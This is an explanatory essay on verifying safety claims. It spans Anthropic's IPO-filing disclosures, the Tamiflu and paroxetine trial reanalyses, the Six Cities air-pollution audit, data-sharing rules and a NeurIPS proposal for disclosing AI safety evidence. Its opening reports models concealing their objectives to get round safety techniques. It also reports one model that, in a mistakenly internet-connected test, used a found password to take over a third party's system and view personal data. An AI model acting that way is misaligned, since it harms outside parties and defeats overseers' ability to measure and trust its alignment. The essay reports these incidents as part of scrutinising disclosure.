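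Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It has therefore warned investors that the alignment scores in its system cards may become less reliable. It also warned that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures.

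Anthropic also described specific failures. Four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One of them, working on a task that could not be completed, found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed someone's personal data (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests before release and paused some higher-risk training environments.

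Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed. That may be only partly right, because Anthropic has separately published an account of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and some of those may be the same failures.

In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing data-security failures as something that might happen when Google already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A company that warns of a risk therefore has a strong legal reason not to imply that it has never materialised.

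Still, the description does not give outsiders a rate to check. They would need to know how many sessions Anthropic ran and how it decided which to count. AISI published both for its July incident.

### Does liability improve safety figures?

One argument that securities law makes safety claims more reliable is that a company that can be sued over a number has a reason to check it. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talk of existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand, whereas risk factors are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy shares. Almazora, citing Reuters, adds that the risk section grew between a confidential draft and the public filing. Lawyers may have pressed for fuller disclosure, or Anthropic may have had more to disclose by then.

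*Carrot or Stick?* (Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, 2016) studied the risk factors companies published when disclosure was voluntary. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. The study covers these warnings, not the accuracy of technical figures.

The opposing argument is that securities law gives companies a reason to say less. A precise refusal rate can turn out to be wrong, while a vague warning is almost impossible to disprove and may protect the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks Anthropic's filing shows this effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and consists largely of repetitive boilerplate. Mills read the same document as unusually candid. Both descriptions can be fair, since the filing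 is frank for a prospectus but much less specific than a system card.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That follows from the law's purpose. A prospectus is supposed to help people price shares, so a danger to the public belongs in it only as far as that danger could cost the company money.

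A company's candid risk disclosures can also be used against it in other courts. On November 10 Anthropic amended its S-1, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Within days Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cited that warning in a California suit against Anthropic and four other developers. A lawyer who saw this would probably advise the next company to disclose less about its risks.

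Consumer-protection law also covers misleading claims, so a company that stays private can still face legal action over them. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for material on subjects that include product safety. Unlike a shareholder who sues, the commission does not have to defeat a motion to dismiss before it sees documents.

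Liability probably makes developers more careful with the figures they publish, but it gives them little reason to publish more of them. It also puts the least pressure on developers to disclose the details that matter most for rerunning a test, such as prompts and grading rules. Leaving these out makes a figure harder to challenge, and shareholders would have to show that the omission misled them before a court would order the company to hand anything over.

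## How reviewers obtained the drug-trial data behind Tamiflu

A company must show a regulator the results of its trials before it can sell a drug, so an official file may already exist when somebody doubts a claim. Securities law usually doesn't provide outsiders with such a file. Between 2009 and 2013, a group of reviewers used regulators' files and a good deal of public pressure to check the Swiss company Roche's claims about its flu drug Tamiflu.

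The reviewers belonged to the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers collect all the trials on a medical question and assess them by a method they set in advance.

### A claim that rested on ten trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in 1999. It concluded that the trials had not shown that the drug reduced complications of flu, and it made Roche say so on the label. In 2000 it cited Roche for claiming otherwise.

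Three years later, Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten of Roche's trials in a paper that Roche supported. They reported that Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most and perhaps all of the later official claims to the Kaiser paper. The US health department said the drug would save lives, and the European and Australian regulators said it would make complications less likely. By the time the 2009 flu pandemic began, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu.

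Roche had never published eight of the ten trials. According to *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (Godlee, 2012), the company's own employees and outside experts it paid had written up the other two. Fiona Godlee was the editor of the BMJ, the medical journal that campaigned on the reviewers' behalf.

An earlier Cochrane review had relied on the 2003 paper. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, objected that nobody could check most of the trials in that paper, and the Cochrane team began looking for their data.

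### Four years of requests

The team started in August 2009 and at first made no progress. Doshi wrote in the BMJ that the public evidence for the drug was "fragmented, inconsistent, and contradictory". Roche offered data under a contract that would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the contract's existence secret. They refused to sign because they could not have explained where their results came from.

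On December 8, 2009, the BMJ published the team's updated review, in which the team no longer trusted the unpublished trials. Smith (2009), in *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*, objected on Roche's behalf that the review might leave out the 2003 analysis. Roche also promised that within days it would release "full study reports" on the ten trials.

A clinical study report is a document a company writes for regulators about a trial. It can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol (the trial plan), the data analysis plan, and detailed tables of results. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (2012) describes how a German health-technology institute compared such reports with journal articles. The reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial's methods and outcomes, compared with 46% for the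 articles.

In 2010 Roche sent the reviewers about 3,200 pages from reports on Tamiflu trials. They did not immediately notice that the reports were incomplete and lacked the protocols and their full history of amendments. When they asked for the rest, and for reports on other Tamiflu trials, Roche refused and kept changing its reasons.

| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' reply |
|---|---|---|
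| October 8, 2009 | Another independent group had begun a similar analysis | Roche could give both groups the same data |
| August 20, 2010 | It had already supplied 3,200 pages | These were a fraction of what it had promised |
| August 20, 2010 | Some reviewers lacked independence, and the team copied journalists into its emails | Roche gave no direct answer when asked for specifics, and the press had a legitimate interest |
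| January 14, 2011 | The reviewers had all the data they required | That was for the reviewers to decide |
| April 26, 2011 | Detailed assessment was a job for regulators | Independent researchers had the same aim and needed the same details |

Some of Roche's concerns were reasonable. The reviewers accepted that patients' privacy needed protection, though they thought Roche could remove the identifying details. They also agreed to share their analysis plan before seeing more data, and did so in December 2010.

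The Tamiflu team was able to get trial reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) without going through Roche. The European Ombudsman had criticised the agency for withholding trial reports on two slimming drugs from other Cochrane researchers. In November 2010 the agency announced that it intended to make study reports public once it had made its decision on a drug. In 2011 it sent the Tamiflu team tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom-of-information request. Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in them, although the agency had redacted very little.

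But the agency had no full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them, so the reviewers still needed Roche to provide them.

In her open letter of October 2012, Godlee asked a Roche board member to make the company honour its promise. By then the reviewers knew of at least 123 Tamiflu trials. Roche had not published 60% of the patient data from its completed phase III treatment trials, the large trials companies run to support approval. Roche replied that it did "not accept or agree with the content of the letter regarding our transparency", as quoted in BioSpace's *Roche Fails to Address Question of Missing Tamiflu Data*. The leader of Cochrane's Nordic centre suggested that European governments sue the company. In 2013 Roche gave way and supplied the full reports.

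### The 2014 results

The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on more than 160,000 pages about Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. The BMJ paper on Tamiflu alone, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), started from study reports on 83 trials and included 20 of them in its formal analysis.

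Tamiflu relieved adults' symptoms 16.8 hours sooner than a placebo (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1 hours). Hospital admissions did not differ significantly (a difference of 0.15 percentage points, −0.91 to 0.78). The drug reduced reported pneumonia by one percentage point, so doctors would have to treat about 100 adults to prevent one case. However, none of the study reports described laboratory or other diagnostic confirmation of the pneumonia. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant.

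When people took Tamiflu to prevent flu, it cut the number who fell ill with symptoms by 55%, but the reviewers found no evidence that it reduced transmission. The drug also caused vomiting in about one in 22 treated adults.

The reviewers also thought less of the trials after reading the full reports. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* (Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2016) compares the risk-of-bias ratings they gave on the basis of partial reports with those they gave after reading the full ones. Of 62 "low" ratings, 34 became "high", as did 28 of 42 "unclear" ratings. No "high" rating improved. The same people made both sets of ratings after a long fight with Roche, and they sometimes found the rating method hard to apply to study reports. Even so, the ratings shifted only towards higher risk, which suggests that the partial reports had made the trials look better than they were.

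Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and warned of serious consequences for public health, according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Peter Openshaw, a respiratory specialist at Imperial College London, thought the new analysis added little to the team's earlier conclusions (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane Review on Tamiflu and Relenza*).

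### A second analysis of Roche's trials

*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) pooled nine trials with 4,328 patients and reached a more favourable conclusion from Roche's data. It used individual patients' data, whereas the Cochrane team had worked from study reports. Roche supplied the data and indirectly paid for the study through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, but neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis, according to the acknowledgments quoted by CEBM (2015), an evidence-based medicine centre in Oxford.

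| Effect in adults, compared with placebo | Cochrane team, all patients | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours sooner | 17.8 hours sooner in all patients, 25.2 in infected patients |
| Hospital admission | No significant difference | 0.6% against 1.7% in infected patients |
| Chest complications | Unconfirmed pneumonia 1.0 point lower | Complications needing antibiotics: 4.9% against 8.7% in infected patients |
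| Nausea | 3.7 points higher | 3.7 points higher |
| Vomiting | 4.6 points higher | 4.7 points higher |

The two teams' results nearly match where they measured the same thing in the same patients, which is good evidence that both calculated correctly. They disagree most about complications and hospital admissions, where the choice of patients matters. Dobson and colleagues concentrated on people whose tests confirmed flu. The argument for this is that a flu drug can't be expected to help someone with a different virus.

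The objection is that Tamiflu may affect who counts as infected. The trials partly relied on a fourfold rise in a patient's antibodies, and Heneghan and colleagues found that such rises were 8% less common with Tamiflu than with placebo. Trial staff had assigned all the patients to Tamiflu or placebo at random, but if the drug moves some patients out of the "infected" group, the patients left in it are no longer a fair comparison. An 8% shortfall seems too small to explain a 63% reduction in admissions on its own. Chance may also have played a part, since the reduction rests on a few dozen admissions at most. If admissions fell among infected patients but not overall, they must have risen among uninfected patients who took the drug, which is hard to explain. (The teams did not pool exactly the same trials, so this argument is only approximate.)

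The Cochrane team replied in September 2015 that it had found insufficient evidence of a difference in admissions or serious complications. Its members also had interests to declare. Tom Jefferson, for example, had once consulted for Roche and later advised lawyers in a case about Tamiflu.

Neither team could tell from these trials whether Tamiflu saves the lives of very sick patients, because most participants had mild illness. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) concluded from observational studies that the drug reduces deaths. Heneghan and colleagues warned that patients have to live long enough to receive a drug, which makes the drug look protective. In a standard analysis of their own data, the risk of death was 25% lower with Tamiflu, but the benefit disappeared once they adjusted for the timing of treatment and other factors.

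A randomised trial, REMAP-CAP, has since tested Tamiflu directly in critically ill patients, producing evidence that reanalysis of the old trials could not have. Results reported in July 2026 covered 442 patients, who had higher mortality over 90 days with Tamiflu than without an antiviral (UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*). RECOVERY, another large trial, is still giving the drug to some critically ill patients, and its investigators say a major harm that nobody had noticed before "would be very surprising".

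### Study 329 and the legal settlement

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents. A 2001 paper presented the drug as safe and effective for them. A medical communications company ghostwrote the paper, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on paroxetine in children. GSK settled that August without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post its trial results online. Researchers later used the postings to study other questions. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used them to analyse all of GSK's trials of the drug, published or not. Nissen and Wolski used them in 2007 to study GSK's diabetes drug Avandia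 and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack. European regulators suspended Avandia in 2010, but the FDA lifted most of its restrictions three years later after experts rechecked a large trial.

Documents from litigation had already raised doubts about how the 2001 paper chose its outcomes. Jureidini and colleagues reported in 2008 that paroxetine had not beaten placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original protocol. The investigators had tested at least 19 more, and paroxetine did better on four of the 27. If a drug has no effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so for 27 independent tests the chance of at least one is

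1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75.

The outcomes in Study 329 were not independent, because they came from the same patients and many of the outcomes measured depression, so the true figure is probably lower. The paper's original authors replied that they had added outcomes before they knew which patients had taken which drug.

Le Noury and colleagues published a full reanalysis in the BMJ in 2015. Using the protocol's outcomes, they found that scores on the main depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. GSK also let them read case report forms, on which trial staff had recorded each patient's progress, but only through a remote-desktop connection. They spent about 1,000 hours on the forms of 93 patients, 34% of the total.

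The forms mattered most for safety. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the team used them to reclassify events that the original investigators had miscategorised, such as suicidal behaviour recorded as "mood lability". The team could not have found these errors from a table of totals, just as the totals for Tesla's airbag crashes did not reveal the missing miles. The team concluded that Study 329 had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

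Some of the reanalysts had worked as experts for people suing drug companies, so their classifications deserve the same scrutiny as GSK's. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how much older trials like this one, with serious data problems, still influence current estimates.

### Rules for registering trials and sharing data

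A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of most drug and device trials after the first phase to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor has to state the trial's main outcomes. It generally has to post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. (The National Institutes of Health puts a similar duty on trials it funds.)

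Many sponsors have missed the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials with results due under the law and reported in 2020 that 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but at that point it had not fined anyone.

The European agency went further in 2014, when it adopted a policy of publishing the study reports that companies submit with new applications, so that outsiders would no longer have to request them. It published the first in October 2016, then suspended most publication in late 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It resumed in September 2023, beginning with new active substances. The policy does not cover older drugs like Tamiflu, whose reports outsiders still have to request, and it started with reports rather than individual patients' data.

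Companies that share patient-level data through the Yale Open Data Access project, or YODA, let Yale decide who gets access. Researchers submit a plan, and those Yale approves analyse the data on a secure system. For the project's first test, Yale obtained Medtronic's data on a protein that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine and gave them to two independent teams. Both reported in 2013 that the protein had little or no clinical advantage over a bone graft. Johnson & Johnson began sharing its drug trials through YODA in 2014.

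Medical journals have also asked for data, with mixed results. Naudet and colleagues (2021), in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, complain that journals require a data-sharing plan but do not ensure that anyone carries it out. Stricter policies work better, though not reliably. In a 2018 study, Naudet's team requested the data from 37 trials in two journals that made sharing a condition of publication, and got usable data for 17. The team fully reproduced the main results of 14 and found errors in two others that did not change the conclusions. It could not check the last because the paper described its methods too poorly.

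Few people use shared data to check a published result. Most requests to platforms like YODA are to study new questions. Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature in 2014 and found only 37 published reanalyses of randomised trials, five of them by completely independent researchers. Thirteen of the 37 reached a different interpretation from the original paper. That share is probably higher than it would be for trials in general, because researchers are more likely to reanalyse a trial they already doubt and to publish when they find a discrepancy.

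### The conditions that made reanalysis possible

Although Roche refused to share its trial reports, the Tamiflu reviewers could get many of them from a regulator. Roche had submitted these reports to get permission to sell the drug, so it could not prevent the agency's later policy change from applying to them. AI developers, by contrast, can mostly choose what they give government testers.

A fixed protocol was just as important in Study 329. Without one, Le Noury's team could only have set its own choice of outcomes against that of the original authors. The equivalent for an AI refusal test would be a dated document, written before the first run, that specifies the prompts, the grader, the permitted exclusions and the threshold. An outsider who later obtained the stored answers could then tell whether the developer had excluded six failures under an existing rule or because they were failures.

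Registration lets outsiders see which trials exist and what each was meant to measure. It came too late for the ten Tamiflu trials, which Roche ran before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The reviewers had to compile their list of 123 trials from registries, regulators' archives and letters to manufacturers. No comparable register covers AI developers' safety tests. If a developer runs five versions of a test and publishes only the most reassuring one, readers of the system card have no way to know about the other four.

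## Research data-sharing rules and the Six Cities reanalysis

Funders and journals can require researchers to share their data, but some data are confidential. In 1997 the US government, industry and Harvard University argued over an air-pollution study that used private health records. They found a way to check the study without publishing the records. The dispute also led Congress to pass a broader rule on access to research data, but few people have used that rule.

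### The study and the dispute

The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. Dockery and colleagues reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. They adjusted for age, sex, smoking, education, body mass and occupation, and linked the difference to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. A second study, using American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults, found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted of the 50 cities with fine-particle data.

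The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on both studies in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles. Industry groups asked for the Six Cities data, and the researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Critics suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or inactive lifestyles, or that a few years of pollution readings were not enough to estimate long-term exposure. Nobody could test these objections without the individual records.

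### The choice of the Health Effects Institute

In April 1997 James Ware, a Harvard dean, asked the Health Effects Institute, a Massachusetts research organisation, to arrange an independent reanalysis and offered it the original data. The American Cancer Society later did the same. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines, according to its report, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). This split made it hard for either side to dismiss the result as bought by the other.

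The institute also included critics in the process. It excluded people affiliated with the two studies from the nine-member panel that oversaw the work, but did not automatically exclude those who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two panel members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this research. A separate advisory board included people from General Motors, Mobil, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association.

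Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel chose one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, after checking whether the leading candidates had done advocacy work on the limits or had close ties to the original researchers.

An agreement signed in March 1998 set the terms of access. Harvard and the American Cancer Society kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team had to work in a dedicated secure computing facility, get written consent before showing the original data to anyone else, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results but took no part in the analysis. Krewski's team presented its plan for public comment in April 1998. AI researchers would call this structured access, meaning controlled use by approved outsiders without public release.

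### The audit of the original records

Before recalculating anything, auditors compared the Six Cities data file with random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. One questionnaire and two certificates were missing. The auditors found two wrong dates of death, and 5% to 6% of the entries on exposure to dust or fumes at work were wrong.

They also found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants. It had removed about 1% of the total follow-up time, mostly in Portage and Topeka, two of the less polluted cities. That imbalance could have biased the comparison, but restoring the lost time and the 14 deaths that occurred during it barely changed the result.

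The pollution records were in worse condition. The original database no longer existed, and nobody could find the rules for discarding doubtful measurements. The auditors inferred from a reconstructed file that the rules had differed between years. When they applied one of the early rules to the later years, Topeka's average changed by 15% and the other cities' averages changed much less.

The American Cancer Society had destroyed its paper questionnaires and death certificates after microfilming them. Programming errors had omitted 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 women's deaths from its study. Correcting the errors raised the number of deaths by about 11%, from the published 51,137 to 56,558. Including the missing women slightly raised the estimated risk from pollution. The auditors could not check any of this study's pollution data, so Krewski's team assembled new data from EPA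 databases and got similar results.

Neither study had a formal protocol that the auditors could consult. For the Six Cities study, they could at least question some of the original researchers, who were present during the two-week audit.

### Original and recalculated risk ratios

A risk ratio of 1.26 means that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

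| Study | Gap in fine particles between those cities | Original risk ratio | Recalculated risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 µg/m³ | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 µg/m³ | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The original calculations were therefore sound. Krewski's team then varied the Six Cities analysis to see whether the result depended on the researchers' choices.

| Analysis | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
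|---|---|
| No adjustment for personal factors such as smoking | 1.33 (1.14–1.54) |
| Adjustment for many more personal factors than in the original | 1.27 (1.09–1.49) |
| People who stayed in their original city | 1.30 (1.10–1.54) |
| People who moved away | 1.08 (0.67–1.76) |
| People who had not finished high school | 1.45 (1.13–1.85) |
| People with more than a high school education | 0.97 (0.71–1.34) |
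| Different statistical model, constant pollution levels | 1.32 (1.13–1.53) |
| The same model, pollution levels that change each year | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) |

Adding more personal factors made little difference, which answers the critics' complaint about smoking fairly well. The last two rows give less support to the original result. The air became cleaner during the study, and when the team used each year's pollution level instead of a long-term average, the estimated excess of deaths fell by half. The true effect may be smaller than 26%, or deaths may depend on many years of exposure, which a single year's reading would capture poorly.

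The pattern by education is also hard to explain if fine particles harm everyone equally. Less educated people may have breathed dirtier air or had worse medical care, or the analysis may have missed some other effect of poverty.

In the larger American Cancer Society data, the team also examined sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil. Adjusting for it cut the risk ratio for sulphate particles from 1.16 to 1.04. The team concluded that more than one component of urban air pollution may raise death rates. The reanalysis confirmed the published numbers but left more doubt about what caused the higher death rates.

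The reanalysis did not end the political dispute. In August 2013 the House Science Committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the Six Cities study (Physics Today, *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data*, 2013). House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena* objected that Harvard, not the EPA, held the full data. The chairman, Lamar Smith, replied in a letter that "only a select few" could analyse the data (House Science Committee, 2013).

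Smith was right that under structured access, everyone else has to trust the chosen team. But a public file with each person's city, age and date of death could have identified many participants. A demand for open data can also be used to exclude inconvenient evidence. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to certain studies if their underlying data were not available for independent checking, which would have counted against research based on confidential health records. A federal court struck down the rule within weeks.

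### The Shelby Amendment

In October 1998, while Krewski's team was at work, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama got a short provision into a spending law. It required the White House budget office to make "all data produced under an award" available through the Freedom of Information Act. The Act had not applied to data that stayed at a university, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a federally funded researcher's data were not government records unless an agency had obtained them.

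The budget office received more than 9,000 comments on its first draft, 55% of them in favour. Business groups wanted to examine the science behind expensive regulations. Universities and scientific societies feared harassment, higher costs and fewer volunteers for medical studies. The final version, which took effect in November 1999, is much narrower than Shelby's wording:

- It covers data behind published findings, and only if an agency has cited those findings in support of an action with the force of law.
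- It excludes trade secrets and anything that could identify a participant.
- It covers new and continuing grants to universities, hospitals and other nonprofits. It does not cover government contracts or, according to the National Research Council's *Access to Research Data in the 21st Century* (2002), federally funded research by for-profit companies.
- It does not cover privately funded research, even if an agency bases a rule on it.

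The amendment would probably not have released the Six Cities records that inspired it, because the most useful ones could identify participants.

Few people have used it. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research*, published in March 2013, cites a government count of 42 requests in the first three years, none of which met the criteria. Eleven concerned older projects, seven were for files that had been destroyed under normal retention rules, and the rest asked for something other than data or were withdrawn. A separate study found that the EPA received only two requests between 2002 and 2012, on perchlorate and lead, and granted both.

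Early counts of requests differ. The National Research Council wrote that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had granted four of its first seven requests, though that count may include releases that did not strictly meet the criteria. In the *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* by GAO, Congress's audit office, 16.4% of 171 institutions said an agency had formally notified them of a request. Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with the roughly 20,000 information requests of all kinds that the National Research Council mentions for a single year. The Congressional Research Service tentatively concluded that neither the promised benefits nor the feared harms had materialised to a significant degree.

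### Promises to share data

Funders have since moved towards asking researchers to plan for data sharing in advance. In 2003 the NIH began requiring a data-sharing plan with applications for more than $500,000. In January 2023 it extended the requirement to all NIH-funded research that generates scientific data, and it now expects researchers to share the data by the time they publish or the grant ends, whichever comes first. The policy allows exceptions for privacy and other legal or ethical reasons.

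To publish in *Science*, authors must give readers the data and computer code needed to assess their paper. *Nature* adopted a similar condition in 2009.

Authors often break these promises. Stodden, Seiler and Ma tested the policy at *Science* by requesting data and code for 204 papers. In 2018 they reported obtaining material for 44% of the papers and said they could reproduce the findings of 26%. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak requested data for 1,792 papers whose authors had said in print that they would share it on request. Only 123 authors, or 6.8%, did so. Both sharing rates are lower than the one Naudet found for drug trials, where usable data arrived for 17 of 37.

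A journal has little power over authors once it has published their paper. Requiring authors to deposit the data before publication avoids this problem, because an editor can check that the files exist.

### What reaches a private AI developer

Funders' data-sharing rules do not apply to a company that tests its own model with its own money. The Shelby Amendment excludes privately funded research, so it would not give outsiders access to the company's data even if a regulator based a rule on the company's system card. If a university team evaluated the model on a federal grant, the amendment could cover only the team's own data.

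That leaves journals and conferences, which can set conditions if a developer submits a paper. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, proposed such conditions for NeurIPS. The conference has had a reproducibility checklist since 2019, and other large machine-learning conferences later copied it.

The proposal covers claims that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, or that its developer has adequately reduced its risks. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or if the paper reports any test for dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons, hacking autonomously, copying itself or deceiving people strategically. The second criterion should stop authors from avoiding the rules by studying a small but dangerous model.

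Authors would have to submit a list of every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would state the model version tested, the test conditions and safeguards, the evidence a reader would need, and what remains uncertain. They would then choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | When it applies | What authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the evidence adds no material risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
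| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a public summary and reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context or description only |

Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of level. The confidential panel would have five to seven members from universities, government AI institutes and independent testing groups. The first trial would cover at most five papers a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take the whole panel 40 to 60 hours, or about 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time for a careful review but probably not for rerunning a large evaluation.

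### How a claim is narrowed

A developer that cannot show its evidence may mention the result, but may not use it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The invented developer from the first section could write that it had measured a 94% refusal rate on a private test, but not that this rate showed the model was safe to release. NeurIPS would label the paper as containing a restricted claim, and would not accept it as an empirical safety paper if its main finding depended on that claim.

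Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model, Frontier-7B, and three claims about it:

- On 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the model stays below the developer's danger threshold. The authors show the panel the prompts, the grading rules and the score for each prompt, so this claim is controlled.
- Safety training raises the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%. Anyone can repeat this test, so the claim is public.
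- The developer saw no escalation of incidents during 90 days of monitoring. This claim is restricted, so it can serve only as background.

The panel accepts the first claim with caveats. The automatic grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors had not allowed for this when they compared the score with the threshold. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, or roughly 100 to 280 of the 2,400 answers. If the score was close to the threshold, that many disagreements could reverse the conclusion, so the panel's approval seems generous.

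The proposal is also not quite consistent about the most dangerous tests. It gives live tests of whether a model can help with weapons as an example of evidence too sensitive even for confidential review, but elsewhere it would send claims about such help to a government institute with the right expertise. The second approach is better because these are the claims that most need an outside check.

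### System cards outside peer review

A developer can avoid all of this by not submitting a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate publication lacks, and that regulators notice the difference. They add that readers learn something about a claim if the company making it cannot meet even the controlled standard.

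The reply works for research papers but not for most safety figures. Anthropic and OpenAI published the refusal rates and virology scores for their 2026 models in system cards, which no conference reviewed. NeurIPS takes about four months to review a paper, while a developer wants its safety evidence ready on the day of release. A company that never submits a claim for review also doesn't reveal whether it could have met the standard.

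Even a research method can become influential without being presented at a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite three well-known training methods as work published "at or around NeurIPS". OpenAI presented its method of training on human feedback there in 2022, but Anthropic released Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles, as a preprint, and it still became influential.

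The rules would therefore mostly affect academics, who need conference publications for their careers. They could still improve some safety figures indirectly, because developers often borrow prompt sets and graders from academic papers. But academics who test a commercial model through an ordinary account may not know exactly which version they used, since only the developer does.

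## Laws that order companies to open their data or models

A legislature can order a company to hand over data or let others test its model, whereas funders and journals have power only over people who want a grant or a publication. The European Union already requires some companies to hand over data under a rule written for social media and search engines, and the rule will soon apply to ChatGPT. Newer AI laws in the EU, California and New York mostly require developers to publish summaries and report to officials.

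### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has individually designated. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these companies' data. Article 40(12), in force since 2023, covers data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts. Article 40(4) covers internal data and is open only to "vetted" researchers, who must be studying systemic risks or the measures a company takes against them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public security, public health, minors and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

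Researchers have been able to request internal data since late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Researchers can request, for example, the results of tests of new features, records of how moderation systems work and logs of changes to them. The company must also supply documents that explain the data, such as codebooks. Similar documents could have helped Whitfield understand Tesla's odometer readings.

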